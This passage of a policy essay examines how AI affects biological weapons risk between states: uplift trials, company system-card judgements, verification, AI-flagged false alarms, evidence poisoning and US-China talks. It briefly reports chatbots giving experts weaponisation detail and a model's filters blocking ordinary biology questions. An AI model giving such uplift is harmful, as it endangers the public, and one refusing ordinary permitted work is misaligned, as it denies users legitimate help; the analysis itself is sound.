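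Anthropic's statements in 2026 come closer to what worries states. In its June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. In August it said that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give practical support on others, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

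Taken at face value, these statements mean that AI can make work on existing kinds of weapons easier but has not yet opened the way to new kinds. In London's terms, that is closer to evolution than revolution. But outsiders cannot easily check this judgement, and a rival government may wonder how close Mythos 5 came to the threshold.

A more recent declaration, in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), rests on much less evidence. The AI company asked 20 novices to write a plan for reconstructing a virus. Ten used Beam, its new model, and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. None did laboratory work. Reflection acknowledged the small sample and a significant outlier, and said it could conclude only that neither model gives novices material help.

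Even that conclusion is doubtful. The analysis had no group with only the internet, so it could compare the two models but not measure what either added. Comparing each new model with an existing one can also hide a gradual increase. If ten successive models each helped 10 per cent more than the last, every release would look harmless, but the help would have grown to 2.6 times its original level.

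Companies and the specialists who test their models sometimes disagree about whether the same answers are dangerous. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* report in which biosecurity experts said several chatbots had given them detailed information on turning pathogens into weapons. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, described one exchange as "chilling". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. Neither the experts' alarm nor the companies' reply is a measurement of uplift. Even when the information is public, a model may help by bringing together facts that are individually easy to find.

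London's call to reduce conflicts of interest has made the least progress. Companies that sell models still write the system cards, and some outside research depends on their money. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the Active Site trial. It and the other main funder each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, although funders had no authority over the design. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. Some dependence is hard to avoid, since researchers usually need a company's permission to test its model without safeguards. It is also hard to know which way the money might bias results, because a company can profit from seeming powerful or safe.

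### From novices to state programmes

Most trials study novices because researchers have worried mainly about terrorists and lone attackers. Stability between states depends on how much AI would add to a programme that already has trained scientists, good laboratories and several years to work, and trials with novices cannot measure that.

Experts might gain less than novices because they already know much of what a model can tell them. But they might gain more because, as Hong and colleagues point out, they can recognise a wrong answer and ask precise questions, which the participants in their study often could not do. In OpenAI's early study, the experts' accuracy did rise more than the students', though neither rise was statistically significant.

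Later written tests suggest a larger gain. In one trial of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found that experts with the model scored almost twice as high on a virus-reconstruction exercise as those with only the internet. In another, which it reported in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a catastrophic scenario. On a scale from 0 to 1, those with AI averaged 0.64 and those without averaged 0.37. None of the plans was fully workable. Both trials tested what experts could write, so they did not cover production, storage and delivery, which held back many past weapons programmes.

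Figures for novices can mislead when applied to states. Suppose a weapon requires ten stages of work and a novice has a 30 per cent chance of completing each. The chance of completing all ten is about one in 170,000. If AI makes success at each stage 1.42 times as likely, the overall chance rises 33-fold but is still only about one in 5,000.

A state programme with a 90 per cent chance of success at each of ten stages would have a 35 per cent chance of completing them all. If AI raised its chance at each stage to 95 per cent, its overall chance would rise to 60 per cent. This would matter far more to a rival than the novice's 33-fold gain, even though the state's chance at each stage would be only 1.06 times what it was.

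It would also be very hard to detect. A trial would need more than 400 experts in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 90 to 95 per cent at a single stage. That is several times the staff of most past biological weapons programmes. Researchers could learn more from fewer people by measuring how much time AI saves, which may be AI's main benefit to a state programme. Even then, they would have to persuade skilled scientists to spend months on the trial.

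The METR essay accepts that studying teams of experts who try to design something new would be substantially harder than running the novice trial. Experts would be difficult to recruit, and researchers would have to decide what counts as success in work that nobody has done before. The work would also need stricter oversight, since a successful trial might create the danger it was meant to measure. The essay still treats the novice trial as informative about other threats, partly because models that score well in one field tend to score well in others. That makes it reasonable to expect experts to gain as models improve, but it doesn't show by how much.

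Governments could run such trials in secret with their own defence scientists, and some may have done so. They could also train models on old weapons-programme data that no company has. Public tests of commercial models would then understate what those governments could do. This is only a possibility, but a suspicious rival would have to consider it.

### How a rival might read the evidence

Researchers have published little about how governments interpret these results, so we mostly have to infer how governments would react. The nearest evidence comes from Parry and colleagues, who surveyed 65 of their forecasters again after telling them the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the chance of a major human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The estimates also moved closer together, though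 the forecasters had seen one another's forecasts as well as the result.

Publication therefore calmed this group a little. But its members had no reason to suspect Active Site of deceiving them, whereas a defence ministry might not believe reassuring research from a rival's country. Despite American openness after 1969, the KGB told Soviet scientists that the American biological weapons programme continued. Even an official who trusted the trial would learn little from it about a rival's weapons scientists.

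A company's alarming declaration may be more believable than a reassuring one, especially if it hurts the company's business. A foreign official could dismiss Anthropic's statement about well-resourced actors as advertising, but would find it harder to dismiss the filters on Fable 5, which at first blocked many ordinary biology questions and so made the product worse for paying customers. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic reduced these mistaken blocks by about 85 per cent in August. The official might conclude that the filters had become more accurate, or that the company had put sales ahead of caution.

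Restricting a model to trusted users makes sense if the main danger is terrorists using it. But a rival government may conclude that the model offers a useful capability that is available to the other side's government but not to its own scientists. OpenAI already gives government partners access to some of its life-sciences work through a pandemic-defence programme, and Google DeepMind is looking to provide Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab with trusted access to its models. Both arrangements have plausible defensive and medical purposes, but so did many of the laboratories that states have suspected in the past.

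Companies could remove this imbalance by releasing every model openly, but that would also help the people whom the restrictions are meant to stop. The case for restricting access is stronger, as long as companies and governments recognise that other countries may see the restriction differently.

Secret evaluations are harder still to interpret. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a classified test found that AI greatly helps weapons experts. If the government that ran the test normally publishes 80 per cent of reassuring results and 20 per cent of alarming ones, its silence should raise the rival's estimate to 31 per cent. If it publishes only 20 per cent of both kinds, silence should leave the estimate at 10 per cent. Silence is therefore more worrying when a government publishes reassuring results more often than alarming ones. The public evidence on novices is fairly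 reassuring, but there is very little on state programmes. A suspicious rival could take the lack of evidence on state programmes as a sign of bad news, although the cost and difficulty of testing experts explain much of it.

The effect of publishing also depends on what the tests find. When specialists have overestimated the danger, as they did before the 2025 trial, publishing the result lowers the fear that might lead a state to arm. If a future trial found that AI greatly helped experts, publishing it could frighten rivals and draw the attention of governments that had shown no interest in such weapons. Theodor Rosebury's open publications may have encouraged the Soviet programme in this way in the 1950s. Keeping the result secret would avoid this, but other governments might then assume something worse than the truth. Researchers could reduce the danger by publishing the size of the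 effect and withholding details that would help someone reproduce it, but foreign governments would still learn that AI had made these weapons easier to build.

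## Whether states can reassure one another

Tests can show what an AI model adds to people's abilities, but not whether a rival has used the model to build a weapon. Inspections could in principle let a government prove that it has kept its promises and let governments with doubts check, but states have seldom agreed to them, and biology is one of the hardest fields to inspect.

### Inspections that reveal too much

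A state can prove that it is not arming by giving its rival enough access to its territory. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) shows that if access had no other effect, two states could always make a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. Close enough monitoring would expose cheating at once, and the deal would spare both sides an arms race or a war.

An inspector who checks a military base for banned weapons usually also learns how to attack the base. Monitoring must therefore be close enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If no level of access meets both conditions, the states cannot reach a deal.

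In their model, a secret effort to arm costs *k* and has a chance *λ* of success in each period. Monitoring detects an unfinished effort with probability *τ*. *G* is what the weapon would be worth to the state, compared with being caught and punished, and *S* is the most that the other side can offer as a reward for compliance. If future gains count as much as present ones, the state complies when

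(*λ* + *τ* × (1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*.

Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 60 and *k* is 1, in arbitrary units. If a secret effort has a 10 per cent chance of success, monitoring needs to detect at least 44 per cent of them. If AI raises the chance of success to 15 per cent, the required detection rate rises to 76 per cent. If a state can safely allow only enough access for a 60 per cent detection rate, it could have made a deal before AI but cannot make one now, even though nobody's intentions have changed.

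The model also assumes that a finished weapon becomes known immediately, so even a state that cheats successfully loses the reward. Biological weapons have often stayed hidden for years, so cheating is harder to deter than these figures suggest.

Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in Iraq. They argue that Saddam Hussein's government no longer had weapons to hide but obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow it, and that this made it look guilty. American intelligence agencies concluded, almost entirely on presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. The lack of direct evidence did not surprise them because Iraq had been so good at concealment. Iraq also wanted secrecy to keep Iran guessing, which fits the case for ambiguity.

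Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept arms limits without inspections. The great powers had most success with limits on large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

According to Coe and Vaynman, the trade-off is worst when a capability is small, resembles civilian work, and can be produced quickly and at many sites. Biological weapons have all of these features. A closed state whose military runs the relevant sites also risks more by opening them than a state with a free press and privately owned laboratories. Russia and North Korea are closed states of this kind, so the states under the strongest suspicion have the most to lose from inspection, whether or not they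 are guilty.

### Technology embedded in civilian life

Dual use alone does not make arms control impossible. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree. They argue that the effect of dual use on arms control depends on what information states need and what they would have to give away.

Inspectors have to look more closely at a technology when outsiders can't easily tell its military uses from its civilian ones. They also see more unrelated secrets when the technology is deeply embedded in the civilian economy and the armed forces. A uranium enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so inspectors have to watch it closely, but few such plants exist, and watching them exposes little of the wider economy. When a technology is both hard to tell apart and deeply embedded, inspectors need broad access in the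 places where it would expose the most unrelated secrets. Volpe calls this combination a "dead zone" for arms control.

Biological design tools seem hard to inspect for weapons work. A company can use the same model to design a medicine or a toxin, so an inspector could not tell which it had designed by examining the model. A record of the company's past requests might show this, but it would also reveal the company's most valuable research.

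The chemical industry is also large, commercially sensitive and full of dual-use materials, yet almost every state has accepted inspections of it. The dead zone is therefore better understood as a warning that agreement would demand a lot of states than as proof that it is impossible.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

States came close to adding inspections to the BWC. After government experts studied possible ways to verify compliance, the parties began negotiating a protocol in 1995. In spring 2001 the chairman, Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, presented a complete draft.

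| | BWC today | Draft protocol, 2001 | CWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Annual forms with no legal force | Compulsory for certain sites, including some biodefence laboratories | Compulsory for relevant chemicals and facilities |
| Routine checks | None | Visits to declared sites chosen at random | Inspections of declared sites |
| Suspicious sites | Complaint to the UN Security Council | Investigation at a party's request, subject to a vote | Inspection at a party's request, unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes against it |
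| Permanent body | A small support unit | A new international organisation | The OPCW |

In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. American officials said that it would not improve their ability to detect violations and would endanger biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. At the review conference that December, they proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the parties suspended the meeting for a year. Negotiations on the protocol never resumed.

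The United States objected that the protocol would have revealed too little about cheats and too much about everyone else, objections that correspond closely to Coe and Vaynman's two requirements. It did have secrets to protect. Six weeks after the rejection, *The New York Times* revealed the American germ bomb and anthrax projects. But supporters of the protocol had a good reply to the first objection. They didn't expect inspectors to catch every violation, but wanted to make cheating riskier and give states somewhere to take their suspicions. Several other governments also disliked parts of the draft, and the American refusal spared them from saying whether they would have accepted it.

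The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) avoids some of these problems because chemical weapons are easier to measure. Its annexes list chemicals of concern, and inspectors can compare the amounts a factory declares with what they find. An army generally needs tonnes of a chemical agent, but a few vials of bacteria can grow into a large stock. Counting what a laboratory holds would therefore reveal much less about what it could make later.

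The CWC's strongest power is the short-notice "challenge" inspection of a suspicious site, but no party requested one in the treaty's first 25 years. A government that requests one may have to reveal secret intelligence, and if the inspectors find nothing, the suspected state can claim it has been cleared.

AI could also make the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals less useful, because models may be used to identify toxic chemicals that are not on them. The treaty would still ban such chemicals as weapons, but routine inspections concentrate on the listed ones. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* called on parties to update verification in light of new technology, including at the treaty's 2028 review conference.

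### An American proposal for AI verification

President Donald Trump revived the question of biological verification in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 (Office of the Federal Register, *Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City*, 2025). He promised to lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust", according to the transcript in *A very thin gruel, indeed*, an essay on the specialist disarmament blog The Trench.

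The speech surprised diplomats, because the United States had been reluctant to discuss verification since 2001. It did not explain what data the system would use, who would run it or what would happen when it found something suspicious. The administration published no plan afterwards and submitted no working paper to the BWC talks in December.

Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state responsible for arms control, discussed the idea at a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December 2025 and suggested that AI could help states complete and improve their confidence-building forms, identify worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect and trace biological incidents, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. These are mostly ways for a government to manage risks at home. The forms and the monitoring of research might help outsiders notice an inconsistency, but DiNanno did not describe a way to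 decide whether a state had broken the treaty. He said that AI might "possibly support eventual verification measures", but did not mention it when he returned to verification at the end of his speech. When an NGO representative asked how anyone would establish that such a system worked, the speakers avoided the question.

Other governments said very little in public. After an American briefing, one participant thought the initiative could keep people busy for a couple of years but lacked substance. Outside specialists said more. Fluegel (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, responded to the speech, as did Cross and others. The Trench reports that some of them outlined how AI might support verification or help analyse the annual forms.

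### The talks in Geneva

The December 2025 meetings were part of a process that the BWC's parties started at their 2022 review conference, when they created a working group to examine seven subjects, including compliance and verification. The group's agenda, as listed for UN Web TV's *10th Meeting, 8th Session of the Working Group* (2026), includes "possible legally-binding measures".

By December 2025 the group's draft report proposed only more talks on compliance and verification, with another working group to develop measures. The parties could not agree on the report, and Russia then blocked the agenda of their annual meeting, which ended after one day. They scheduled three more weeks of talks for 2026.

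The first of those weeks, in February, brought modest progress, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026). According to CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026), the Russian delegation called the discussion only a "first reading" of the text, a description the Brazilian chairman firmly rejected. In August delegates had trouble formally approving passages they had already accepted in private. That session also ended with only a procedural report, and a seventh revision of the draft followed on 27 August, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

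The group therefore approached its last session of 2026 without having agreed on any verification measure, whether or not it used AI. No review conference has met since 2022. Because the parties decide by consensus, one government can block a proposal that all the others support.

A scientific advisory body might be easier to create than an inspectorate. Without inspecting laboratories, it could give governments a shared estimate of what AI makes possible. That would address doubt about the technology's capabilities, but not about whether a particular state has adopted it. *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention* (Lopez Conte, 2026) describes talks on scientific advice and practical tools organised by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Another UNIDIR article, *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat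 spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026), argues that new measures should also cover threats to agriculture and materiel. A wider scope would make the treaty more complete but give any future inspectors more to check.

### Why most alarms would be false

An AI verification system would probably search large amounts of data for signs of illicit work. Suppose the world has 10,000 relevant biological facilities, of which 10 are illicit, and the system identifies 90 per cent of the illicit sites but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It would flag about 109 sites, of which only 9 would be illicit.

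The system would have usefully narrowed the search from 10,000 sites to 109, and cut the chance that an unflagged site was illicit from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,900. But a flag by itself would mean only an 8 per cent chance that a site was illicit, and a government could easily mistake "90 per cent accurate" for a 90 per cent chance.

| Innocent sites wrongly flagged | Total sites flagged | Share of flagged sites that are guilty |
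|---|---|---|
| 1% | 109 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 19 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 90% |

Countries with the most laboratories would also face the most false alarms. An innocent country with 100 facilities would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. One with 1,000 would expect about ten, so the United States and China would almost always be under suspicion.

Coe and Vaynman's model, like that of Debs and Monteiro, assumes that monitoring can miss cheating but never raises a false alarm. If false alarms are possible, more monitoring could make peace less stable. In the earlier example of preventive attack, a government that expected to lose 400 from a rival's weapon and 20 from attacking would attack if it saw a 5 per cent chance that the rival was guilty. A flag that was right 8 per cent of the time would therefore be enough to prompt an attack. If the government attacked after every such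 flag, about 100 of its 109 targets would be innocent.

Follow-up visits could change this. Suppose inspectors visit every flagged site, recognise 80 per cent of the illicit ones and wrongly condemn 2 per cent of the innocent ones. They would condemn about nine sites, seven of them illicit, so the chance that a condemned site is illicit would rise to 78 per cent. For a cleared site, the chance would fall to just under 2 per cent, below the attack threshold. The number of visits would be manageable, since the OPCW inspected about 240 industrial sites a year before the COVID-19 pandemic.

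The visits would help this much only if they relied on evidence that the original search had not used. A second computer system examining the same records would tend to repeat the first one's mistakes. If it confirmed 90 per cent of the guilty sites but also half of the innocent ones, only 14 per cent of the sites it confirmed would be guilty. Inspectors would need to interview staff, compare equipment with a site's stated purpose and take samples where the host agreed. The search results should stay confidential until a visit is complete. Visits would carry less stigma if inspectors also went to some unflagged sites at random, as the 2001 protocol would have allowed.

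All these calculations assume that somebody knows the error rates. Only about two dozen state programmes are known, so designers would have few real cases on which to test a system. If a system recognised nine of ten past programmes in a test, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true detection rate would run from 55 to almost 100 per cent. Past programmes may also be a poor guide to a small one that relies on AI. A government that learned which signs the system relied on would try to avoid producing them.

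### How false data could create suspicion

False evidence can mislead a system that searches public papers, job advertisements, shipping records and satellite images. A hostile state could forge purchase orders for a rival's laboratory, or publish fake research under the names of the rival's scientists. The Trench's *Evidence Poisoning* calls the corruption of open-source evidence a crisis that nobody is ready for.

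A forger could make a country appear to have a weapons programme without building a convincing case against any single site. Suppose that planted data raise the false-alarm rate in a country with 100 innocent laboratories from 1 to 10 per cent. The system would then flag about ten laboratories instead of one, and analysts might mistake ten separate forgeries by the same author for a national programme. The FBI did something similar when it used a single double agent to tell Soviet intelligence that the American programme had continued after 1969.

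A guilty state could also benefit once forgery is common, because it can dismiss accurate evidence as fake or plant so many false signs elsewhere that inspectors have no time to check its sites.

Investigators can partly protect against tampered evidence by recording where each piece came from, giving more weight to sources that an accuser could not have altered, and letting the accused state see and answer the case against it. The last step is difficult because governments rarely want to reveal how they obtained intelligence. Control of the model used to assess the evidence also matters. Russia is unlikely to accept a finding from a model that an American agency trained on American data, and the United States is just as unlikely to accept one from a Russian model. An international body could run the model, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no body with the staff or authority to do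 so.

### Declarations and visits

States could start with better declarations. A declaration commits a government to an account that later evidence may contradict, although a false one is easy to write, and Iraq misled inspectors with its own for years. AI tools could translate the forms, compare them from year to year, point out gaps and help smaller governments complete them. This would modestly improve a system in which about two parties in five file nothing.

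Visits give more information, but their effect depends on the politics around them. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in 1992 to visit one another's biological facilities, and exchanged some visits in 1993 and 1994. Russian visitors reported signs of continuing weapons capacity at a drug factory in Indiana that the US Army had built for biological weapons during the Second World War. Russia never opened its military laboratories, so the main British and American doubt remained when the process lapsed.

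Georgia tried a different approach in 2018, when it invited foreign experts to visit the Lugar Center, a laboratory that Russia had accused of "double purpose" research. Russia declined to take part and kept making its accusations, but the visit could still reassure undecided governments. This kind of openness helps most when a state's critics are willing to accept a good result, and may not help at all if they find the accusation useful.

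Vaynman's 2026 book argues that uncertainty from events such as a change of leader can help adversaries reach arms control agreements, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026). Syria since the fall of Assad shows how much a new government can change. Britain told the OPCW's Executive Council that 42 munitions from the old programme had been destroyed in August 2026, and welcomed the return of Syria's rights under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But nobody can plan for such a change, and more information does not always produce restraint, since Bas and Coe found that good monitoring can make a watching state complacent.

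### Tracing an attack to its source

A state that cannot verify what weapons its rival has may still be able to deter their use. If investigators can identify an attacker, the attacker has to expect retaliation.

Suppose a covert biological attack would bring a state a gain of 20, and punishment a loss of 100. If the state runs no risk of punishment when it does not attack, a 20 per cent chance of identification cancels the gain. But if it already runs a 50 per cent risk of punishment for an outbreak it did not cause, the chance of identification has to reach 70 per cent. Attribution deters only to the extent that attacking makes punishment more likely, so careless accusations weaken deterrence by leading states to expect blame even if they do not attack.

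Britain has supported a plan for a network of laboratories to analyse toxins from living things, which would help the OPCW in cases such as Navalny's poisoning. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, it also asked the OPCW to identify who had used riot-control agents in Ukraine. A Ukrainian national report had blamed Russia, and Britain said that the OPCW's staff had confirmed that the report's methods were sound.

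The UN secretary-general can investigate alleged use of biological weapons under rules that date from 1989. In October 2026 Russia, China, Iran and 15 other states called for a review of those rules, according to *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The rules are old enough to justify a review, but several of these governments have disputed findings against themselves or their allies, and a review could make investigations easier to block.

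Better attribution would reassure states mainly about future attacks, because it weakens one of the main attractions of biological weapons, the hope of killing without being identified. It would not reveal a hidden arsenal or deter a government that wanted its weapon for a war in which it no longer cared about concealment.

### Defences and how they look to others

Defences reduce what a state loses if its rival has armed. In the earlier game of arming and restraint, an unarmed state that faced an AI-assisted weapon received a payoff of −4, and it armed once it thought the chance that its rival had armed was above one-seventh. If better hospitals and vaccines raised that payoff to 0, the threshold would return to one-third, and a payoff of 1 would raise it to one-half. At 2, the state would do as well unarmed as armed against an armed rival, so suspicion alone would never give it a reason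 to arm.

Improving defences has a large advantage over verification, because a state can do it without its rival's cooperation and without knowing whether its rival has a weapons programme. Many of the same measures would also help against natural disease, so the spending would be useful even if the feared weapon never appeared.

Some defences look offensive, as the American biodefence projects reported in 2001 did to some arms-control specialists. Even vaccinating troops against a rare disease could mean either that a government fears an attack or that it is preparing to use the disease as a weapon.

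Governments can reduce the problem by choosing defences that would do little to help an attacker. Disease surveillance, cleaner indoor air, stocks of protective masks and factories that can quickly produce many kinds of medicine can all be developed without creating a new threat. Research on particular future weapons does require creating one, and AI may make that research more tempting by increasing the number of possible weapons to study. Where such work is necessary, a state could declare it, involve foreign scientists and share the resulting vaccines. Sharing vaccines would also remove one reason for suspicion, because the state could not attack with a disease against which only its own side was protected. However, sharing them might reveal a weakness in the state's defences, so Coe and Vaynman's trade-off applies here as well.

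### The US–China dialogue

Talks between governments could reduce doubt about AI itself. In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Beijing to start a dialogue on AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that analysts had named AI-designed biological weapons as one of the two countries' shared concerns. At a second summit in Washington in September, the two governments announced further talks for November and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

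US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that the US-China talks on AI could cover the spread of biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. This is an easier subject than the two states' own laboratories, because neither state wants terrorists to have such weapons, but cooperating on it would not show either government what the other's scientists were doing.

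In November Bessent said the two countries also expected to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This may be the most useful part of the dialogue for biological and chemical weapons. Shared methods would let each side interpret the other's published test results and repeat some tests itself, which could reduce doubt about capability. Governments would still have to decide which results to publish, and each might suspect the other of withholding the worst ones.

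Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the planned channel to work, the United States and China would first have to require AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. A working channel could help if, for example, one side discovered that criminals had stolen a biological AI model, or wanted to explain an alarming laboratory accident before the other assumed the worst. It would be less useful for accusations of secret weapons work, because a government would deny them whether or not they were true.

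Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent later said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement has little bearing on biological weapons, because a state can develop them with humans making every decision.

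Competition limits how far the talks can go. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September summit's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, though he sees some value in the dialogue as a confidence-building measure. Russia and North Korea, the states under the strongest suspicion, are not part of the talks.
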